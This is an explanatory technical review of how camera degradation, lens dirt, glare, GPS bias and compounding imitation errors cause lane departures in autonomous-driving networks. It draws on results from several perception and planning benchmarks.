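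A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. A car turning at 20 degrees a second rotates 0.6 degrees during a 30 ms exposure. If its camera has a 60-degree field of view spread over 1,920 pixels, even distant objects blur across about 19 pixels. This blur is worst in turns, when steering depends most on the image.

Headlights also limit the exposure. They can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas next to them. Light that reflects off two lens surfaces can form a ghost image, usually with less than a ten-thousandth of the original light's strength. At a ten-thousandth, a headlight's ghost image would still be ten times as bright as the dark road behind it. Liu and colleagues photographed a night street with a phone camera at exposures from 5 to 40 ms. Two riders became easier to see as the exposure grew, but at 40 ms, flare from the headlights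 behind them covered much of both.

### Water, mud and ice on the lens

The main front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, where the wipers can clean the glass. *WoodScape* (2019) notes that the surround cameras on the outside of a car lack this protection. According to *Let's Get Dirty* (2019), tyres throw mud and water at them, and the wind deposits dust. Mud dries quickly and then stays in place, while water and foam keep moving.

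A lens gathers light across its whole opening, so a small speck close in front of it dims part of the picture without hiding anything completely. A speck 2 mm wide in front of an opening 4 mm wide blocks at most a quarter of the light from any one direction. A patch of mud wider than the opening blocks some directions entirely, and enough mud blocks the whole view. A raindrop bends light like an extra lens and sits too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft blob in which a lane line can shift, blur or vanish. Condensation spreads a haze over the whole image. Ice can distort the image like a raindrop or haze it like condensation, depending on how thick and clear the ice is.

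Dirt and other marks on the glass stay in the same place in the image as the road moves past, while falling rain changes from frame to frame. *Raindrops on Windshield* (2021) used this to label its images, outlining each drop once and copying the outline to later frames, with a new manual label only every 50 to 100 images. Detection software can use the same property to find dirt and then switch on a washer. However, *SoildNet* (2019) warns that a detector that often mistakes clean glass for dirty will empty the water tank.

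### Black, frozen and late frames

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed the ways each part of a vehicle camera can fail and used the list for tests in a driving simulator. Water or condensation in the housing, an electrical overload that destroys the circuits, or an image processor that stops responding can leave the camera with no image. If the processor hangs while correcting lens distortion, the picture freezes.

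Software can easily recognise an all-black frame. A frozen image is harder to detect when the car is waiting at a red light, because a healthy camera would also send nearly identical frames. A late frame looks normal, so software can detect the delay only from its time stamp. At 20 m/s, a frame that is 100 ms late shows the road as it was 2 m earlier. Missing frames can appear as a frozen image if the receiving software repeats the last frame until a new one arrives.

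### How often these conditions occur

Datasets of dirty images are large, but they don't measure how often lenses get dirty. *Raindrops on Windshield* contains 8,190 images, of which 3,390, or 41%, show drops. In *SoildNet*, 70,000 of 144,053 images are completely clean, and the other 51% show some dirt. These percentages depend on how the researchers selected images. They wanted enough dirty examples to train a detector, and *SoildNet* excludes many near-identical frames. Neither dataset reports how many hours per thousand driven a lens is dirty, or how long a typical mark stays on the glass.

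The Swedish recordings come closest to measuring how often glare occurs. The institute lists six days out of 47 with especially high readings, all with the sun directly in view, but this count covers only one fixed camera, facing one way, in one autumn. The sun's motion limits how long it stays low in the sky. At a latitude of 45 degrees at the equinox, the sun takes 57 minutes to climb the first 10 degrees above the horizon, and as long to descend through them in the evening. The Swedish study did not measure how much of that time a car spends driving towards an unclouded sun, which depends on the roads and the weather.

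There is even less evidence on hardware faults. Engineers normally rate each fault in a failure analysis by how likely and how serious it is, but Ceccarelli and Secci left these ratings out because they had no reference data to base them on. Their list shows which camera faults are possible, such as a frozen image, but not how often they occur.

### Effects on perception by day, in rain and at night

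In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) compared results under real conditions by running an occupancy network on recorded images from six cameras. The network divides the space around the car into small boxes and predicts what fills each one. For each type of object, the score is the number of boxes the network correctly labelled as that type, divided by the number that either the network or the true labels assign to it. If 100 boxes contain a car, and the network finds 80 of them but also marks 60 others as car, the score is 80/160, or 50%. The figures below are averages over all types.

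| Condition | Frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 4,449 | 30.26 |
| Rain | 1,088 | 29.80 |
| Night | 602 | 16.76 |

Rain changed the score by only half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in the overall score (about 28.6 to 31.1, allowing for similar frames from the same drive). The rain category includes every frame from a rainy drive, whether or not there was water on the lens, so this result is not evidence that drops on a lens are harmless.

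The score fell by nearly half on night drives. Darkness probably explains most of the drop, but the night drives also pass through different streets and contain different objects. A lack of night examples in training could also contribute. Only a tenth of the test frames come from night drives, and if the training drives have a similar mix, the network had few dark roads to learn from.

Que and colleagues also artificially damaged 1,000 frames on which the network normally scored 28.9. The score fell to 25.2 when they halved the brightness and to 23.4 when they doubled it. Added sensor noise reduced it to 18.2, a slight blur with a spread of one pixel to 13.8, and a four-pixel blur to 3.5. Night exposures produce blur and noise, so these results fit the low night score. The mild effect of brightness is less informative about tunnel exits, because dimming or brightening a well-exposed picture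 leaves most of its detail intact, whereas a saturated sensor never records the detail.

Old data also reduced accuracy. When the network's result was late, the system reused the previous one and shifted it to allow for the car's movement. The share of pedestrian boxes labelled correctly fell from 14.8% to 11.6% when the reused result was half a second old, and to 8.1% when it was a full second old. In a bench test with a simpler stand-in workload, between 0.027% and 0.152% of results missed a 100 ms deadline, which at ten frames a second is one late result every one to six minutes. However, the workload normally took 95.5 ms, leaving almost no time to spare, and the test did not include a camera or its data link.

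The scores are low even on undamaged images. Que and colleagues had compressed the network to fit a small, low-power chip, and they state that it detects pedestrians far less well than a braking system needs. The relative loss at night is therefore more informative than the scores themselves, though it may differ in a stronger network. The network produces a map of occupied space rather than steering commands, so a score of 17 can't be converted into a number of lane departures.

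### One blocked camera compared with darkness on all of them

Carmakers fit several cameras partly so that the car can tolerate the failure of one. If mud blocked each of six cameras 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be blocked about 6% of the time, but all six together only one trillionth of the time. Real blockages are not independent, since one wet road can soil several lenses within minutes. Even so, some cameras will usually stay clearer than others, and the software can compare their images where the views overlap. A camera that shows a featureless brown patch where its neighbour shows a kerb probably has mud on it.

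Nightfall reduces the light for every camera at once, so comparing their images reveals nothing unusual, and adding more cameras of the same kind doesn't help much. Headlights, more sensitive sensors or a different type of sensor can help. If a shared power supply or image processor fails, it could also disable all the cameras together, even if every lens is clean. Low sun usually shines into only the cameras on one side of the car and leaves the rest usable.

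A single blocked lens can still do serious harm. The side and rear cameras may not show the lane ahead, so they can't replace a blocked front camera. Most networks have been trained on at least some night driving, but a network that always received six good images in training had no examples from which to learn to ignore a bad one, and it may treat mud on the lens as part of the road. Que and colleagues did not test blocking just one camera, so their night result doesn't show how much harm that would do.

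## How a wrong input becomes a steering error: the analysis

A damaged image or a false position can take a car out of its lane only by changing the steering. If nothing corrects the error, geometry determines how far the car travels before it crosses the lane line. Whether the controller corrects the error depends on what the camera still shows and what the network learned in training.

### From wheel angle to lane departure

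The usual model treats the car as a bicycle, with one front wheel and one rear wheel on the centreline. If the tyres don't slip, a fixed wheel angle takes the car round a circle. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026) gives the curvature of that circle, at the middle of the rear axle, as

$$\kappa = \frac{\tan\delta}{L}$$

where *δ* is the angle of the front wheels and *L* the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. On a straight road, *δ* is also the steering error, because the correct angle is zero. Curvature is the change of heading per metre, so after *s* metres the car points *κs* radians away from the lane. Adding up the sideways movement along the way gives

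$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad s_{out} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,m\,L}{\tan\delta}}$$

where *m* is the spare room on each side. With an error of 1 degree, a wheelbase of 2.8 m and 0.8 m of room, the curvature is 0.0062 per metre, a circle with a radius of 160 m. The car reaches the line after 16 m.

| Steady wheel-angle error | Distance to the line | Time at 50 km/h | Time at 20 km/h |
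|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 51 m | 3.6 s | 9.1 s |
| 0.5° | 23 m | 1.6 s | 4.1 s |
| 1° | 16 m | 1.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 2° | 11 m | 0.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 5° | 7 m | 0.5 s | 1.3 s |

The distance the car travels before leaving its lane is inversely proportional to the square root of the error, so an error one tenth the size still takes the car out of its lane in only about three times the distance.

Small steady errors are normal. In *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) measured a 2011 Nissan Leaf whose steering wheel turns 17.3 degrees for each degree at the front wheels. They had to correct the steering-wheel reading by a constant 2.7 degrees to match the car's straight-line driving. That is 0.16 degrees at the front wheels, enough to take the car over the lane line in about 40 m if neither a driver nor a controller responds.

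The formula describes the motion of the rear axle, but the front corner of the car crosses the line first. If the front bumper is 3.7 m ahead of the rear axle, the corner crosses after about 13 m in the 1-degree example, or 0.9 s at 50 km/h.

Tyre slip has the opposite effect, because most cars turn less sharply at speed than the geometry predicts. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) accepts the no-slip model as long as the sideways acceleration stays below half of *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and *g* is gravitational acceleration. On a dry road with *μ* = 1, the limit is 4.9 m/s², and the 1-degree error at 50 km/h produces 1.2 m/s². *On Maximizing Lateral Clearance of an Autonomous Vehicle in Urban Environments* (2019) also uses the model up to about 14 m/s (50 km/h), on the grounds that a more detailed model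 brings no substantial benefit at those speeds.

The no-slip model did less well in Aertssen and colleagues' measurements. In cornering, its errors in predicting the Leaf's path five seconds ahead were about three times as large as those of models that include slip. With their measured weights and tyre stiffnesses, the standard formula for steady cornering gives about 19 m to the line at 50 km/h, instead of 16 m, and 26 m at 100 km/h. The simple formula therefore underestimates the distance slightly in town and by much more on a motorway, though a car at 100 km/h still covers 26 m in less than a second.

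### Brief errors and steady ones

Suppose the 1-degree error lasts 0.1 s at 50 km/h and the wheels then return to straight ahead. The car has moved less than a centimetre sideways, but it now points half a degree away from the lane. If nothing corrects its heading, it reaches the line more than six seconds later. That gives a working controller plenty of time to steer back, so a single bad frame is usually harmless.

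If the same error lasts 0.5 s, the car has moved 15 cm sideways and points 2.5 degrees off when the error ends, and it reaches the line about one second later. Slow steering doesn't help much, because the lag that keeps the wheels from reaching the full wrong angle during a brief error also delays their return, so the final change of heading is the same.

A car with a steady steering error can still stay in its lane if the camera shows the lane correctly. For example, a misaligned steering rack might add 1 degree to every command from a controller that steers along an arc towards a point on the lane centre, a distance *ℓ* ahead. As the car drifts to one side, the point shifts towards the other side of the camera image, and the controller steers back harder until its correction cancels the added degree. The car settles at an offset of ½*κℓ²* from the lane centre, where *κ* is the curvature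 caused by the added degree. This is the distance the car would have drifted over *ℓ* metres without correction. The offset is 5 cm when the point is 4 m ahead, as in Bench2Drive's standard controller, and 70 cm when it is 15 m ahead.

A camera turned 1 degree to one side also produces a limited offset. The whole lane appears rotated, so a car steering toward a point 15 m ahead settles about 26 cm from the lane centre.

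A frozen image removes the correction altogether. Suppose the image freezes on a straight road just before a bend with a radius of 160 m. The bend requires a wheel angle of 1 degree, but the controller keeps commanding zero, so the car leaves its lane 16 m into the bend, as in the table.

### A controller that mixes camera and GPS

With two inputs that disagree, the steering depends on how the network combines them. The simplest assumption is a weighted average. Let the lane centre seen by the camera be at zero and let a GPS bias shift the route sideways by *b*. The controller aims at

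$$y^{*} = (1-w)\cdot 0 + w\,b = w\,b$$

where *w* is the weight on the GPS route. Once it has settled, the car drives *wb* metres from the centre, and it stays in its lane only if

$$w < \frac{m}{|b|}$$

If a controller gives GPS a weight of *w*, a 3 m GPS bias moves the car 3*w* metres. With 0.8 m of room, the largest safe weight is therefore about 0.27. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 has a weight of zero because it has no GPS input. A modular system that follows a mapped path by GPS alone has a weight of one.

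| Sideways GPS error | Example | Largest weight that keeps the car in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 m | 68% limit of the car receiver in Ford's highway campaign | 0.42 |
| 3 m | The bias above | 0.27 |
| 3.88 m | 95% limit of the same receiver | 0.21 |
| 11 m | One satellite received by reflection, in the earlier example | 0.07 |

The limit on the weight is lower on narrow roads. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much position error a car can tolerate from American lane widths and vehicle sizes. A mid-size car has 0.85 m of room on freeways but only 0.48 m on local roads, so the weight there must be below 0.16 to tolerate a 3 m bias. The paper's actual requirement is stricter because it allows localization to fail only about once in 100 million hours. On freeways, the sideways error must be within 0.20 m 95% of the time.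 To reduce the highway receiver's 3.88 m error to 0.20 m, a controller would have to give the receiver a weight of about 0.05.

*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) calls limits of this kind far too restrictive because they are based on road geometry alone. A car in the outermost lane can drift across the edge line without danger if the shoulder is wide, while the same error on the other side puts it in the path of traffic in the next lane. This is a fair objection to treating every lane departure as a crash, but it doesn't change how far the bias moves the car.

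An error in the car's estimated heading also moves the GPS target point, and the effect grows with distance. A 1 degree error moves a point 5 m ahead by 9 cm and a point 50 m ahead by 87 cm. A position error moves both points by the same distance but changes the direction to the nearer one much more. A 3 m error changes the direction by 31 degrees at 5 m and by 3.4 degrees at 50 m. A network that learned to steer towards the target point would therefore steer more sharply in response to a GPS jump when the point is close.

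The model also gives a rough time for a jump to take effect. If the weight is 0.5 and the controller steers towards a point 10 m ahead, a 3 m jump moves that point by 1.5 m, and the car crosses the line after about 11 m, or 0.8 s at 50 km/h. A false position that lasts for a single reading, which is 0.1 s at ten readings a second, would have little effect.

Real networks may not behave like an average with a fixed weight. A network might follow the route only while it roughly agrees with the lane lines, so that a 3 m error affects steering more than a 30 m one. A bias close to a lane width could make the network follow the neighbouring lane, which looks equally valid in the camera image. The weight could also rise at night or in fog, when the image contains less information. An experimenter can't read *w* from a network's parameters, but can estimate it by adding a known bias, measuring how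 far the car shifts and dividing that distance by the bias. If the result changes with the size of the bias or with the scene, the linear model doesn't fit.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

Most end-to-end controllers learn by imitating an expert driver, but once they drive, their own errors change what they see next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound as a result, and that the extra cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

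$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost of a drive, for the learned controller on the left and the expert on the right, and *T* is the number of steps. The error rate *ε* is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encountered.

One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that follow it. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, errs once in 10,000, and never gets back into its lane after an error. Over a minute, or 600 steps, the chance of a mistake is about 6%, and a mistake leaves the car outside its lane for 300 steps on average, so the expected number of steps outside the lane is about 18. The bound is 36 steps. Over two minutes the expected number is about 69, nearly four times as many. A controller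 that always recovers within ten steps would average at most 0.6 steps outside the lane in one minute and 1.2 in two.

This worst-case bound assumes that each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and that the training error counts every disagreement with the expert as a full mistake. Ross and colleagues call it tight, meaning that some problems reach quadratic growth, but errors may grow much more slowly in lane keeping. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the controller's inability to get back on track, and adds that the extra cost can't exceed the number of steps. In the one-minute example, the bound reaches that cap at an error rate of one in 600 and is uninformative above it.

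Steering fits the first assumption better than the second. A network's steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so a strict count would treat nearly every frame as a mistake. Counting only errors above, say, half a degree would miss a steady error of 0.1 degrees, which takes the car over the line in 51 m. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some problems with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth. The proof covers smooth controllers with simple randomness, and it does not show whether driving is one of these problems.

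Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), puts the network's own mistakes into the training data:

1. Record the expert driving and train a first network on the recordings.
2. Let that network drive, in some versions with the expert in control part of the time.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the network reached.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

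For the best network from this process, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where *ε<sub>N</sub>* is the lowest error that any single network could achieve on the situations collected during training, *O*(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with *T*, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert needs only a few steps to undo the damage, *u* is small and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If the wrong action puts the car into a ditch, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the square returns. That fits a result in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proves that an expert who answers questions is no help in the worst case.

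Letting a half-trained network drive a real car is dangerous, and Chen and colleagues name the need for an expert on call as DAgger's main drawback. SafeDAgger, a variant, queries the expert only when it estimates that the network's actions differ greatly from what the expert would do. DAVE-2 avoids the problem by training on shifted pictures that simulate the view from a car that has strayed. Waymo's ChauffeurNet was a research network that worked from a map and a list of surrounding objects. According to VentureBeat's *Waymo tests AI driving system that learns from labeled data* (2018), its developers instead added synthetic near-accidents to the equivalent of 60 days of expert driving, and in simulation the network could then recover from slight deviations.

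All of these methods teach a network what to do from an unusual position, but they don't normally teach it to interpret a degraded image. After a half-second camera fault, recovery training should help once the image is clear again, because the car is then off-centre with a good view. During the fault, both the position and the image may be unfamiliar to the network.

### A test of recovery: *Shift & Drift*

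In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested recovery by disturbing the steering and acceleration of simulated cars. They ran five planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. Three had learned by imitation. One, CaRL, had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network drives in simulation and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. The fifth, PDM-Closed, followed hand-written rules.

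White noise added a new random error to the steering rate at every step. Correlated noise added errors that lasted about half a second, like those a crosswind or misaligned wheels might cause. At the highest setting, the white noise had a standard deviation of 17 degrees per second at the front wheels. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, traffic rules and comfort. Each score for driving with noise is an average over three runs.

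| Planner | How it works | No noise | Strong white noise | Strong correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

According to the paper's formulas, the correlated noise was about half as large as the white noise at any moment, yet every planner scored lower with it. Errors in the same direction add up, while independent ones partly cancel. PlanTF's nine-point gap is well outside the spread between runs, but Diffusion Planner's gap is not, because its results varied by about 7.5 points under each kind of noise.

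In one scenario, Diffusion Planner drifted away from the lane centre for several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed near the centre in the corresponding test. Diffusion Planner's drift looks like the compounding of errors that Ross and Bagnell described. The imitation planners had trained to recover from artificially disturbed positions, but that training was evidently not enough for disturbances of this size.

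The comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference. CaRL had an advantage because its reward was close to the benchmark's own score, and Canevaro and colleagues say that the effects of reward, closed-loop training and the planner's flexibility have yet to be separated. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025), which compared 14 planners in nuPlan with more realistic surrounding traffic, also found that those trained in closed loop drove best and most steadily. In its hardest cases, however, every learned planner got abruptly worse, while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic driving.

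The simulator gave the *Shift & Drift* planners correct positions for their own car and everything around it, so they could always detect the drift. None of them used a camera, and a network with a bad image has less information than they did. A planner that fails to recover with perfect information would probably also struggle after a sensor fault, but CaRL's good result doesn't show that it could handle a false position.

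### Shortcut learning

The network may rely on an input that predicts the expert's action well in the training data, but for a reason that won't hold later. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or causal confusion when the network mistakes a correlation for a cause.

The weight in the GPS model could arise this way. Suppose the camera gives the lane centre with a typical error *σ<sub>c</sub>*, the GPS route gives it with a typical error *σ<sub>g</sub>*, and the two errors are independent. The mix with the smallest average error puts

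$$w = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

on the GPS. With a camera error of 10 cm and a GPS error of 2 m, *w* is 0.0025, and a 3 m bias moves the car less than a centimetre. But if the positions in the training data were accurate to 5 cm, as a simulator or a survey-grade receiver could make them, the best weight is 0.8. The same bias on the road then moves the car 2.4 m. Training did its job correctly in both cases, and only the second network will leave its lane. The experiments with false target points test how far real networks behave like this.

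A network can also learn to ignore a working camera. Steering changes slowly, so the car's recent motion is a good guide to the next command. A minute of driving at ten frames a second gives 600 frames. If the expert's steering changes in only 30 of them, repeating the last command is right 95% of the time. A network that does this has a low training error but misses the start of every bend. On a straight road it would also keep steering correctly when the image goes black, so tests on recorded driving can make it look robust to camera failure.

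Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in which adding speed as an input makes a network drive worse. A car waiting at a red light has a speed of zero and its brakes on for many frames in a row, so the network may learn to brake whenever the car is stationary. The car then stays stopped when the light turns green.

One of the oldest remedies is to give the network a single frame, so that it has no past motion to copy. Yann LeCun and colleagues used this method for steering nearly two decades before Chen and colleagues' survey, and DAVE-2 uses it too. However, a single frame doesn't show how other cars are moving. Other developers give more weight in training to the moments when the expert's action changes, because copying fails at those moments. ChauffeurNet's developers withheld the car's past motion from half of the training examples, so the network had to learn to drive without it.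 Chen and colleagues caution that most studies of these remedies used simplified settings, and that nobody had yet shown a gain in the most demanding benchmarks.

Withholding an input during training could also reduce reliance on GPS. A network that receives no route in half of its examples has to find the lane in the image. But if every position it did receive was accurate, nothing in its training taught it to discount one that is present but 3 m off.

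## Tests on recorded driving

Researchers can find out how much a network relies on its cameras by damaging the images in recorded drives and comparing the path the network plans with the path the human driver took. These open-loop tests don't require a car, and every network gets the same streets and faults. They can show that damaged images change the plan, but a small change doesn't prove that the network could drive with those images.

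### Path error and collision rate

Many of these tests use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives. Each drive lasts 20 seconds and has images from six cameras. For each frame, the network typically plans six points covering the next three seconds. The L2 error is the average distance between those points and the places where the human's car actually was:

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

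where *p̂<sub>t</sub>* is the planned position at step *t*, *p<sub>t</sub>* the human's, and *T* the number of steps. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that hit another road user, assuming that everyone else moves exactly as in the recording.

Neither the L2 error nor the collision rate measures lane departure. At 15 m/s, a plan that is 2% too slow ends 0.9 m behind the human after three seconds, which does no harm. An error of 0.9 m to the side adds the same amount to the L2 error but takes the car over the line in a 3.5 m lane. The collision rate doesn't include cases where the car leaves an empty road.

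*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a curb collision rate, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road. This rate comes closer to measuring lane departure but does not count crossed lane lines. It also includes some marked edges that a car can drive over, so even the human driver's path sometimes crosses one.

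UniAD has an optional last step that adjusts its path to avoid other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the curb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it did nothing to keep the path on the road.

### Driving with blank images

The simplest test of whether a planner needs its cameras is to replace every image with a blank one. In *Bridging Past and Future*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) tried this on BridgeAD, a planner that receives camera images and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, but no ego state. Li and colleagues tried it on a version of VAD whose planning stage receives the ego state. They also tested Ego-MLP, a small network that uses no cameras and plans from the car's speed, acceleration, heading and command.

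| Planner | Images | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | All six cameras | 0.59 m | 0.09% | not reported |
| BridgeAD | Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% | not reported |
| BridgeAD | Blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% | not reported |
| VAD with ego state | All six cameras | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with ego state | Blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP | None | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
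| Straight ahead at current speed | None | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

BridgeAD needs its images. Without them its error is 2.76 m, more than three times that of a rule that continues straight ahead. Much of that error may lie along the road rather than across it, because a network with neither images nor a speed reading can't tell whether the car is doing 5 m/s or 15 m/s. The error therefore doesn't measure how far the car would be from its lane.

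Losing all five cameras other than the front one increased BridgeAD's planning error by only 9 cm, although the collision rate more than doubled from a very low base. The front camera evidently supplies most of the information the planner uses on these drives. Zhang and colleagues did not report results with the front camera blocked and the other five working, which matters more for lane keeping.

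VAD's error also rose by only 9 cm, even though all its cameras were blank. It could no longer detect objects or map the road, but it still planned paths close to the human driver's. Planning such paths doesn't require camera images, since Ego-MLP matches VAD's normal error without any. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing the present motion is usually right.

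The recording also helps a blind planner in bends. Suppose the human enters a bend with a radius of 160 m at 10 m/s. The recorded car has a sideways acceleration of about 0.6 m/s², and a planner that receives this figure can continue the curve without an image. It gets credit for steering the human had already begun. If the planner were driving, nobody would have turned the wheel, so the acceleration would still be zero and the car would go straight on.

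A planner can therefore look robust to camera loss because it was hardly using the camera. VAD gives some indication of this. With blank images, its L2 error hardly changed but its curb collision rate rose by half, so it had been using its cameras partly to stay on the road.

VAD was far more sensitive to its speed input. When Li and colleagues halved the reported speed and left the images unchanged, the error rose from 0.37 m to 3.19 m. With a reported speed of zero, the error reached 6.16 m because VAD planned to stay almost still. The curb collision rate fell to 1.23% because the planned path was so short that it seldom reached the curb.

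### Weather, darkness and blur

Real faults usually leave part of the image intact. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboDriveBench, a benchmark that adds artificial darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur to nuScenes, each at three severities. Every condition covers 5,689 frames.

The benchmark compares UniAD and VAD with planners based on vision-language models, which take in images and text and output a path as text, either as a list of coordinates or as a list of future speeds and curvatures. These models sometimes output text that doesn't describe a path. The usual scores leave those frames out, so Liao and colleagues also calculate a score that adds a penalty for them.

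The table shows plain averages over the six faults, calculated from the published results. RoboDriveVLM is the team's own planner. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA are earlier designs that the team rebuilt on the same language model, so their results may differ from those of the original versions.

| Planner | L2 error, clean | L2 error, damaged | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
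| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.94 m | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.86 m | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.81 m | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.56 m | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 m | 0.44 m | 0.14% | 0.18% |

UniAD performed worst under motion blur, which raised its error to 1.18 m and its collision rate to 1.18%, nine times the clean rate of 0.13%. That ratio can overstate the effect because the counts are small, about 67 frames compared with seven out of 5,689, and neighbouring frames can show the same near miss.

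Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based planners withstand damaged images better than UniAD and VAD. The table supports this for collisions, but part of the advantage may come from inputs other than the images. The rebuilt DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the last two seconds, and OpenEMMA receives the car's speed and curvature over the last five, so both can extrapolate from past motion, as Ego-MLP does.

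OpenEMMA's results look very much like extrapolation. Its error stayed between 1.07 and 1.11 m for every fault at every severity, and between 1.06 and 1.10 m when the images were intact but the text prompt was corrupted. Since heavy fog did no more harm than light fog or a garbled prompt, the increase from 0.95 m is weak evidence that the images had any effect. A run with blank images would show how much the cameras contribute, but RoboDriveBench doesn't include one.

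Averaging over severities hides sudden failures. RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar had an error of 0.39 m in mild darkness, 0.40 m in moderate darkness and 0.91 m in the most severe darkness. The researchers left the lidar data undamaged in this test because lidar, a laser scanner, supplies its own light. In the most severe darkness, the planner still did no better than the camera-only version, which had an error of 0.89 m, so the network didn't switch to the working lidar.

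Randomly deleting words from the text prompt, to imitate lost data packets, raised the error of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM from 0.43 m to 1.92 m, more than any of the image faults did.

### A planner that explains its path

Alpamayo R1, a model with ten billion parameters, takes in several camera views and the car's recent motion. It outputs a planned path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, along with a short reason for the plan. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, altering the images from all cameras with four levels of noise, two changes of brightness and two densities of fog.

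The average error was 2.00 m on clean images, 2.09 m in dense fog and 2.30 m under the strongest noise. Continuing straight at constant speed gave an error of 6.32 m, so even with noisy images the model did much more than extend a straight line. It may still have extrapolated in a more sophisticated way. A learned planner without cameras would be a harder comparison than a straight line, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj name such a comparison as a next step.

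The average error hides larger changes in individual plans, because a plan can move from 2 m left of the human's path to 2 m right of it without changing the error. The researchers therefore also compared each plan from a damaged image with the plan from the clean image. Under the strongest noise, the two plans differed by more than 5 m in 70.6% of clips, a difference they describe as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed.

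The 5 m is not a distance on the road, however. By their definition it is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert a_t - b_t\rVert^2} = 8\,d_{rms}$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* and *b<sub>t</sub>* are the two planned positions and *d<sub>rms</sub>* is the root-mean-square distance between them. A value of 5 m therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.6 m. If the gap grows evenly along the path, it is 1.1 m at the end, and some of it may lie along the road. Some of these plans would leave the lane, but the threshold alone doesn't imply a departure, let alone one across several lanes.

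The written reasons changed too. In one case, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" became an instruction to keep the lane because no other road user needed attention. The model gave this reason as confidently as the correct one. *D* averaged 4.1 m when the wording stayed exactly the same and 21.8 m when it changed, corresponding to typical gaps of about 0.5 m and 2.7 m.

Even the weakest noise changed 18.1% of the explanations, although it left the average error at 2.01 m. Some of these changes may have little to do with vision, because the model samples its words partly at random. The researchers fixed the random seed, so the same image always gives the same answer, but a tiny change in the image can still change one word, and the plan may change with it.

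Dimming the images to 40% of their original brightness changed 39% of the explanations but added only about 5 cm to the error. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the car's past motion kept the path steady. They present the dimmed images as a simulation of entering a tunnel, but dimming a good recording is a milder test than a real change in light.

### Countermeasures tested on recordings

Extra sensors helped RoboDriveVLM in most conditions other than severe darkness. In the heaviest fog, for example, lidar and radar cut its error from 0.75 m to 0.44 m, even though the researchers had also added fog to the lidar data.

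Liao and colleagues also let the network adapt to sensor faults. Before the test, they ran it on 32 samples from the test data, treated the most confident answer from any sensor combination as correct, and trained the network towards that answer. The average collision rate on damaged images fell from 0.18% to about 0.15%, and the L2 error stayed about the same. A car that drives into fog would have to collect such samples there before the network could adapt.

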